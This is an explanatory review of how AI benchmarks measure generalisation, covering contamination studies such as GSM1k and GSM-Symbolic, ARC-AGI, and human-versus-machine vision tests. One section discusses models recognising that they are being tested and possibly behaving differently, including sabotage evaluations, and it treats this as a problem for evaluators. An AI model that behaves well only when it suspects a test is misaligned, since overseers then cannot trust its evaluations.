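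Models trained with more computation still scored higher after the practice, so it hadn't hidden real differences by making every model equally good. The fitted curve also described MMLU scores even better than before. But the adjusted score estimates how well a model would do after a standard preparation, which suits a researcher who wants to know whether training methods have improved. Someone who will use the model as it is needs the unadjusted score, in the format that matches the intended use. Outsiders also can't apply the correction to a model that its owner won't let them fine-tune. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend the correction as a default for benchmarks, partly because benchmarks of similar skills often rank the same models differently.

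Training on similar problems can raise a model's test score as much as training on the test itself. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. One copy trained on GSM8K's training problems and scored 91.7% on the test problems. Another trained on the test problems and scored 91.9%. On MATH, a harder collection, both scored 74.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that testing a model on unseen items no longer reveals much about generalisation.

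A less worrying reading is that the second copy is a poor measure of what memorising could achieve, because a model that still gets 26% of the problems wrong after training on them has clearly not memorised the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions did leave a large gap on MATH. The model scored 42.0% after training on solutions to the training problems and 64.2% after training on the test problems. The harm from contamination therefore depends on both how many items leaked and how the model trained on them.

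### GSM1k: new questions written by people

The direct way to test for contamination is to write a new test, as the ImageNet team did. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, calling the new test GSM1k. Their employer, Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write problems without help from any language model. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and had to invent new ones needing the same number of steps. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the checks, which included a second person solving each one without seeing the answer. The team then discarded more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, leaving 1,205 problems.

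Three checks tested how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both. None of these checks is precise enough to exclude a difference of a few points. Only 14 people took part in the timed test, and the two old models were too weak to reveal much.

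| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 |

For a model scoring near 75%, chance alone can produce a difference of about 3.4 points in either direction, which means many of the smaller changes are weak evidence. The pattern across models is more informative. If GSM1k were simply harder, models with similar GSM8K scores should have lost similar amounts, but Phi-2 lost six points while Llama 2 70B lost less than one. Whole families, such as Phi and Mistral, scored lower on the new test at almost every size, while the leading models of the time did not.

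To test whether memorisation explained the drops, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to drop more, but the relationship was loose. One model's score fell by 7.2 points although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Another group of models had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data, and their scores hardly fell. The drops may also have arisen because developers collected training problems similar to GSM8K's, or reused the test set by choosing between versions of a model based on their GSM8K scores.

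A model whose accuracy doesn't drop on new problems may still have seen the old ones. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose accuracy didn't drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. The formula *c*(1 − *a*) also implies that a model that is 95% accurate on new problems can gain at most five percentage points, even if every test item leaked. The GSM1k result therefore suggests that GPT-4o could solve new problems of this kind about 93% of the time, but it can't show that GPT-4o had never seen GSM8K.

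### GSM-Symbolic: the same questions with new numbers

Each of the 1,205 problems cost about $150 to write, but a program can make new versions of old problems for almost nothing. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, with blanks for names and numbers, and with rules to keep the answers sensible. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 problems each. Other versions added one or two clauses that made the problem longer, or one statement that did not affect the answer. The researchers tested 25 models.

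| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

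Changing only the names lowered the models' accuracy less than changing the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that the models were copying patterns of reasoning from their training data and could not do genuine logical reasoning. The study attracted wide attention, and several objections followed.

Longer problems are harder for any solver that makes occasional mistakes. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, a solver gets 86% of three-step problems right and 77% of five-step ones, with no change in how it reasons. The drops in accuracy when clauses are added are therefore weak evidence about memorisation.

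In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, Desi Ivanova and two colleagues question whether the drop from changing names and numbers is statistically significant. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, averaged 82.1% on the 50 new tests, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and scored 88.0% on the original 100 problems. If the original problems are just one more test of the same sort, that score is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that treats the 88.0% as exact, so it divides the gap by the much smaller uncertainty in the average of 50 tests, which makes the gap look like 12 standard errors. Under the critics' analysis, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant change, three did worse on the new problems and one did better. In a later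 version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues agree that their results are not significant on these assumptions, but reject the assumptions and see little value in extensive testing of this kind.

The critics have the better argument, because the claim was about how models handle problems in general, and 100 original problems are a small sample. Their analysis is also consistent with a modest effect, since most of the models did at least slightly worse on the new versions. When the critics limited the analysis to sets of seven models from different families, to avoid counting near-copies, the evidence for a general decline was on the border of significance.

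The new problems were also harder in a way that has little to do with memory. In the paper's example template, a child has between 100 and 500 toys, compared with 62 in the original problem. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models correctly add numbers of different sizes. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this template right 82.1% of the time, and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the model's drop, though the estimate covers only one template.

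Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models again and recorded every answer. Their analysis allows each template its own difficulty, so that 50 versions of one problem don't count as 50 separate pieces of evidence. Performance changed significantly for eight of the 20 models. The numbers in the new problems were larger overall, contrary to what the original paper had said, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Reliance on learned patterns seemed the best remaining explanation for only two models. A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model was unaffected, and all the models were small and from 2024 or earlier. But the evidence no longer supports a single conclusion about language models as a whole.

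### Irrelevant statements, and the models of 2026

The statistical objection does not apply to the result for irrelevant statements, because every model did significantly worse when these were added. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

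*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran the test in March 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Apple, where the original team worked, had not released these problems, so the new study used Claude Opus 4.6 to add irrelevant statements to 1,000 problems, 945 of which were usable. Accuracy on those fell about as much as in the original study. The new study then used GPT-5.5 to check whether each statement was truly irrelevant. This check ruled out, for example, a statement that the same item had been on sale for €12 last month, because it leaves two prices to choose from. Only 117 problems remained, and on these each model's accuracy fell by between zero and two points, which chance could explain.

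GPT-4o is the most informative of the three models because it dates from 2024. Its large drop also disappeared, so the choice of problems made the difference rather than two years of progress. Many of the original "errors" may have been reasonable guesses about why somebody would mention a fact. However, with 117 problems, the rerun could miss a drop of three or four points. The judge, GPT-5.5, was also a language model, and might have rejected as ambiguous the statements that mislead language models. It kept 12% of the problems and a second judge kept 36%, although the drops vanished with either. Asking people to solve the same problems would better separate unclear questions from poor reasoning. The kiwi problem does seem clear, because small kiwis still count towards the total.

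### Tests with a date and tests under lock

A test written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, has new problems every year, and researchers use each year's set to test models trained before it. Each set soon becomes unsuitable for testing newer models, which may have trained on it. By October 2026, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* included both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 in the list of benchmarks it checks its training tasks against.

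A model might also score lower on newer problems because they are harder. Comparing it with an older model can help separate the two explanations. Suppose a model scores 70% on problems published before its training ended and 55% on later ones, while a model trained before either set appeared scores 50% and 42%. Greater difficulty then accounts for about eight of the 15 points, and leaks could account for the other seven. This assumes that greater difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which was not true of the CIFAR-10 classifiers. Recent problems may also not be novel, since a contest problem set this year may closely resemble one from 1995.

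The alternative is to keep the test private. Scale AI held back GSM1k at first and promised to publish it by June 2025. To test a company's model, it had to send the company the questions, so it kept a few problems in reserve that no model had seen. The Kaggle staff recommend treating a test as leaked once anyone posts it online or sends it to a model. They prefer competitions, in which every entrant faces the same new task at the same time. Competitions can also leak, as when some teams in a contest to predict earthquakes found a research paper that described and graphed the test data, and used it to improve their entries. Readers must also trust whoever holds a private test, because nobody else can repeat the measurement. The Kaggle staff accept this, and would rather have a result that is hard to repeat than one that leaks may have spoiled.

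SWE-bench Verified is an example of how a public test can become less useful. It gives a model real faults from public software projects and runs automatic checks on the model's repairs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the checks it audited rejected correct repairs.

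The leaked problems make scores too high and the faulty checks make them too low, but the two errors don't cancel out. Suppose the checks for one problem in ten accept only the repair that the project's own programmers wrote. A model that works out its own repairs will fail most of these problems, so it can't score much above 90%, but a model that remembers the published repairs can. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming.

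### Problems that nobody had solved

A training set cannot contain an answer that nobody knows. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

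This one result supports a stronger claim about novelty than any score on GSM8K could. The model can't have copied or paraphrased the answer, because the problem had been unsolved for 80 years. Nobody has to estimate how similar the test item was to the training data, or trust an answer key. The Kaggle staff point out that tests of reasoning are easiest to design when the answers are hard to find but easy to check, as proofs usually are.

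The success does not show how far the model had to go beyond its training data. That data presumably included many papers on related problems, and a new proof may combine known methods in a way that nobody had tried. Combining familiar parts still counts as generalisation, an assumption behind the SCAN experiments. Only people who know the field can judge how large the step was, by comparing the proof with earlier work.

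A single success also doesn't establish a success rate. If a model has one chance in 1,000 of solving each open problem and its developer tries it on 1,000 of them, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. A developer that announces only successes would therefore probably have one to announce, as would a developer whose model solves half the problems, so the announcement alone can't distinguish the two models. To estimate a rate, a developer would have to list the problems in advance, say how many attempts the model had at each, and publish the failures. Even that rate would apply only to problems chosen in the same way, since some problems are open because generations of mathematicians failed to solve them and others because hardly anyone tried.

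### When the model recognises the test

A model may have seen the test questions in training, and it may also detect that it is being tested. Researchers have found that recent models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some behave differently when their written reasoning mentions a test. This hardly matters for arithmetic problems, but it is a serious problem for tests of conduct, such as whether a model would misuse access to a company's computers.

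Tests of this kind create their own distribution shift. The rules "never sabotage the work" and "never sabotage the work when this looks like a test" both forbid sabotage on every item that looks like a test, so no number of such items can show which rule a model follows.

If a model behaves well in all 1,000 trials, researchers can ordinarily conclude with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of such situations. If the model recognised 900 of the trials as tests, only the other 100 show how it acts when it does not recognise a test, and the upper limit rises to about 3%. If it recognised all of them, the trials set no upper limit. Researchers also have to find out which trials the model recognised, and its output may not reveal this.

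*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests for research sabotage, distinguishes two reasons a model may recognise that it is being tested. Sometimes the task itself arouses suspicion, because developers probably don't yet give models work with such high stakes. If the model will meet the same tasks in use, it should be just as suspicious there, so the test is still a reasonable guide. At other times, details of the surroundings give the test away, such as files or tools that no real workplace would have. The model may then behave differently without those clues. To tell the two apart, the researchers collected records of models doing real work and compared them with the tests.

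If a model can recognise that it is being tested, that weakens claims about its behaviour more than claims about its ability. A model can't solve an open problem merely by noticing the test, so a success still shows that it can do the task, although a failure might mean that it didn't try. Good behaviour in a test supports a claim about behaviour in use only if the model couldn't tell the test from use, or would have acted the same way if it could.

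## Giving people and machines the same test

Lake and colleagues taught people and networks the same invented words, so they could compare the two directly. Most of the other experiments tested only people or only machines, so differences in the items, instructions and scoring could explain any difference in the results. Two other families of tests also allow a direct comparison. One uses distorted photographs, and the other, ARC-AGI, uses puzzles meant to be new to everyone who takes them.

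### Distorted photographs

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. Five sets each used one kind of change, such as turning photographs into sketches or silhouettes, or giving a cat an elephant's skin. The other twelve used changes including noise, blur and rotation, most of them at several strengths.

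Each person sat in a dark booth and saw a picture for a fifth of a second before a meaningless pattern replaced it. They then chose one of 16 categories, such as chair or dog. The researchers kept the viewing time short because most of the networks process an image in a single pass, while a person with more time can look again. The participants gave 85,120 answers in total.

The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets. People still did better on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The amount of training data made the largest difference. Standard networks trained on about a million ImageNet pictures did much worse than similar networks trained on up to 940 million pictures.

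### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still get different pictures wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with error consistency, which asks whether two observers err on the same items more often than their accuracies imply. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of items that both get right or both get wrong should be

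$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency compares the observed share with this expected share:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person and a network each get 80 of the same 100 pictures right. If their errors are independent, the expected share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. κ then depends on how many of the 20 pictures each gets wrong are the same.

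| Pictures both got wrong | Pictures both got right | Observed share | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 15 | 75 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |

On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system, had a similar κ with people (0.066), and its errors were very similar to ResNet-50's (κ = 0.711). Networks with quite different designs also tended to fail on the same pictures.

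The 2021 study found that more accurate models were closer to people in which pictures they got wrong, but only on the five sets where people were more accurate than the models, not on the other 12. On sketches, one of those five sets, a few models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures agreed more with people than with standard networks.

A high κ doesn't prove that two observers work the same way. Two sorting programs can follow different steps and always produce the same list. A low κ between a person and a network is better evidence of a difference, but only when compared with the κ between two people, who also disagree. Unequal accuracy also limits how high κ can go. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%. Two observers with those accuracies must disagree on at least 21% of the pictures, so their κ can't exceed 0.56, even if the network misidentifies every picture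 that the person does.

### Distortions ordered by difficulty for people

A person has no fixed training set, so it is unclear what "out-of-distribution" means for people, and there is no obvious way to say how much blur equals a given amount of noise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore reanalysed the same recordings and placed every distortion on a scale of how hard it was for people:

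$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}} - \bar{l}_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

Here *l* is the logit of a person's accuracy, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the bar means an average over people. *s* is the standard deviation for undistorted pictures. If the average logit is 2.94 on undistorted pictures (95% correct) and 0.85 on blurred ones (70%), and *s* is 0.5, the score is about −4.2.

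The 65 combinations of distortion and strength fell into four groups. In the hardest group, people were only guessing, and their errors hardly matched one another's. Low agreement between people and models is uninformative in that group, yet averages over all distortion strengths include those pictures.

The ranking of the models changed between the two middle groups. On moderately hard pictures, the errors of convolutional networks were more human-like than those of vision transformers, a newer design, but the reverse was true on harder pictures. Models trained on pictures with captions ranked high in both groups, but no model came close to the overall agreement between people.

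The scale is still limited because it matches pictures by how hard they are for people, and most conditions had only four participants. Two distortions that are equally hard for people may differ in how unfamiliar they are to a network.

### New to one and familiar to the other

A sketch of a dog is outside the training population of a network that has seen mostly photographs, but people have looked at drawings since childhood. Networks can also have practice that people lack. In the 2021 study, three networks whose training had included pictures with altered colours and blur did unusually well on pictures with noise or low contrast. Ordinary networks did just as well when Geirhos and colleagues trained them on the same altered pictures, so the advantage came from practice with distortion.

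For models trained on pictures from the web, the researchers can only guess which kinds of picture the models had already seen. They think it unlikely that CLIP, which trained on 400 million captioned pictures, had seen cats with elephant skin, but likely that it had seen many greyscale photographs. The same test set can therefore test one model under distribution shift and another on familiar kinds of picture. People and models also have different past experience, so a difference in their scores may come from that experience rather than from how they learn.

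### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to reduce this problem. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses small games with no instructions, so a player must also discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

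ARC Prize, which runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public before the launch. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that it did not select them for skill at puzzles, and that it paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed.

People's official score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 shows that untrained people can solve each game, which is a weaker claim than that a typical person can solve them all. According to a description of the testing posted by the forum user brianpeiris, ten people tried each game, and a game was eligible only if at least two of them completed all its levels. Six or more people completed many of the games, but a game that only one person in ten can finish would still pass this rule about 26% of the time.

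The score also depends on how many actions a player uses. ARC Prize first compared players with the second-best person on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck matter too much, because one early choice could rule out the shortest solution. The baseline is now the median number of actions among people who completed the level, which is a demanding standard because it leaves out everyone who gave up.

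Models have improved very quickly on all three versions of ARC-AGI. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, The Decoder described the first two versions as effectively saturated, while every leading model scored below 1% on the new games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December 2026 results.

| Test | Earlier best | Best in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, competition with limited computing | 24.03% (2025) | 91.25% |
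| ARC-AGI-3, same minimal set-up for every model | Below 1% (March 2026) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, developer's own set-up | No comparable score | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

People's official score on ARC-AGI-2 is also 100%, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

### What success on a new puzzle shows

The case for ARC-AGI is that every puzzle has its own rule and the final test puzzles are secret, so stored answers are of little use and a solver must learn each new rule from a few examples. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A high score is meant to be evidence of part of that ability.

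This inference assumes that the solver has had no more relevant practice than a person, which is doubtful. Vakde says in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept needed in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. His small model started with no knowledge and learned from the puzzles in an hour and a half. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Other teams train on large numbers of artificial puzzles. A secret puzzle can then be a new combination of familiar parts, like the commands in SCAN.

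The test's own creators have found weaknesses of this kind. ARC Prize concluded that many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles could be solved by methods that had little to do with general intelligence. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues argue in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that the performance of leading models still depended on how well their training had covered a subject.

People also bring practice to the test, after years of dealing with objects, shapes and numbers, so practice alone isn't enough reason to dismiss a machine's success. The scores support the claim that recent systems can find new rules of a familiar general kind from little evidence. Researchers could measure how much the special practice contributed by giving an older model the same practice, as others did to correct scores on GSM8K.

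Computing power is a weaker objection than it used to be, because the competition strictly limits it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in twelve hours on four graphics cards, with no internet connection. It scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on one card. But Frieder attributes these results to many separate design and training choices, so the system's success on new puzzles is partly due to engineers who knew what kind of puzzle to expect.

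The format of the input also matters. People see a coloured picture, while a language model often receives the same grid as a string of symbols. A person would find it much harder to notice a symmetrical pattern in 900 digits than in a picture. A model that fails on the digits may lack the rule, or it may only have trouble detecting the shapes. Giving people the digits would help show how much the format affects performance.

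ARC Prize says that solving ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of general intelligence, because its games have fixed mechanics and clear goals.

### Performance and competence

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance, which comes from linguistics, to comparisons of people and machines. Competence is what a system knows or can do, while performance is what it does on a particular occasion, which may also depend on the time allowed, the instructions or the way it has to answer. A difference in performance is evidence of a difference in competence only if these conditions did not cause it.

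In ARC-AGI-3, for example, software called a harness passes the state of the game to the model and sends back its moves. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The alternative, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
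| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra's higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 for the set of games compared with $26,000, so a larger computing budget doesn't explain the improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features had already tripled an earlier model's score. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% by building a larger agent system around it.

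The adapter seems fairer than the standard harness on memory when comparing models with people, because people can remember what they were thinking from one move to the next and don't have to rely only on written notes. With the adapter and at its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies, since it gives them all the same help.

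Another harness let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze game, the model built separate tools for navigation, combat and tracking patrols. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its tests could not run code and had no scratch pad. A fair test could give people both of these aids or take them away from the model.

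The test conditions can hide people's abilities too. People might have done better with more than a fifth of a second to look at each distorted picture. The 2021 results therefore show that some models beat people at recognising objects from a brief glimpse.

Instructions can work like the hint in the fortress experiments. Suppose a model solves 20% of some puzzles without an instruction to look for a common rule and 80% with it, while people solve 70% and 85%. A researcher who gave the instruction only to the model would rank it ahead of people, 80% to 70%. Testing both the model and people with and without the instruction would show that the model is far behind when it has to infer what the task requires, and nearly level when the instruction states it.

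Whether such a hint is fair depends on the claim being tested. In ARC-AGI-3, the player is supposed to discover the goal, so stating it would remove part of what the test measures. In an object recognition test, explaining the answer format removes a source of error unrelated to vision.

### Many people or many items

Psychologists usually test many people on a few items, while machine learning researchers test a few models on thousands of items. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language studies that treated their words as fixed, meaning that the statistics allowed for chance in the choice of people but not of words. Such a study can show that people respond differently to its particular words, but researchers often drew conclusions about words in general.

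If we ignore the noise in single answers, the standard error of an average score that is meant to apply to new people and new items is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{I}}$$

where *P* people with standard deviation σ_P answer *I* items with standard deviation σ_I. Suppose that people differ by 10 points and puzzles by 20. With 200 people and five puzzles, the standard error is 9.0 points. An analysis that treats the puzzles as fixed gives 0.7 points, which is correct only for those five puzzles.

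A machine test often has the opposite weakness, with many items but few models. If three models are tested on 10,000 items and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error for models in general is 5.8 points, almost all of it because there are only three models. The small number of models doesn't matter for a claim about one named model, although repeated runs of that model may still differ. For broader claims, it is unclear what population the models come from. The 52 models in the distorted-picture study also made many of the same errors, so they provide less information than 52 unrelated models would.

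That study reversed the usual practice in psychology by collecting an average of nearly 950 answers from each person. The researchers wanted careful control over the screen, the timing and people's eyesight, and they needed several people to see the same pictures. Their design is good for finding out which pictures are hard, but less good for measuring how much people differ. To compare people and models in general, a study needs many people, many models and many items, with every person and model answering the same items.

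### Matching the two fields' ideas

People and models can use different kinds of generalisation on the same test. Ilievski and colleagues compare how cognitive science and AI define, produce and evaluate generalisation. They match three kinds of human generalisation with AI methods.

| Kind | What a person does | Related methods in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Forms a general schema from particular cases | Classification, clustering |
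| Extension | Applies the schema to further situations | Few-shot and continual learning |
| Analogy | Changes the schema to fit a new context | Transfer learning |

The match is only approximate. On their account, people tend to form sparse concepts that they can combine or carry into new subjects, while statistical models learn patterns and probabilities that may fail far from the training data. The word "transfer" can also mislead, because a network that keeps its learned features when it trains on a new task may not be doing anything like what a student does when applying the general's plan to a tumour.

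The two test families correspond to different rows of the table. Recognising a dog in a noisy photograph mostly requires extending a known category, while solving an ARC-AGI puzzle requires abstracting a rule from a few cases. A model could match people on one and score far below them on the other.

Ilievski and colleagues also point out that a model should sometimes memorise. It should remember that Paris is the capital of France, but recognise a vase it has never seen. Researchers need to decide whether they expect a model to memorise or generalise before they call an answer a failure to generalise.

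They think that when people and machines work together, it is enough for the results to match human concepts, even if the process differs. Errors that differ from a person's can even be useful. In the earlier example with 100 pictures, a person and a network are both wrong on 15 pictures if their κ is 0.69, but on only four if it is zero. A doctor who wants a second opinion would prefer the network with a κ of zero, provided she can tell whether to believe it or herself when they disagree. This has proved difficult in many fields, and teams of people and AI have done worse than the better of the two alone.
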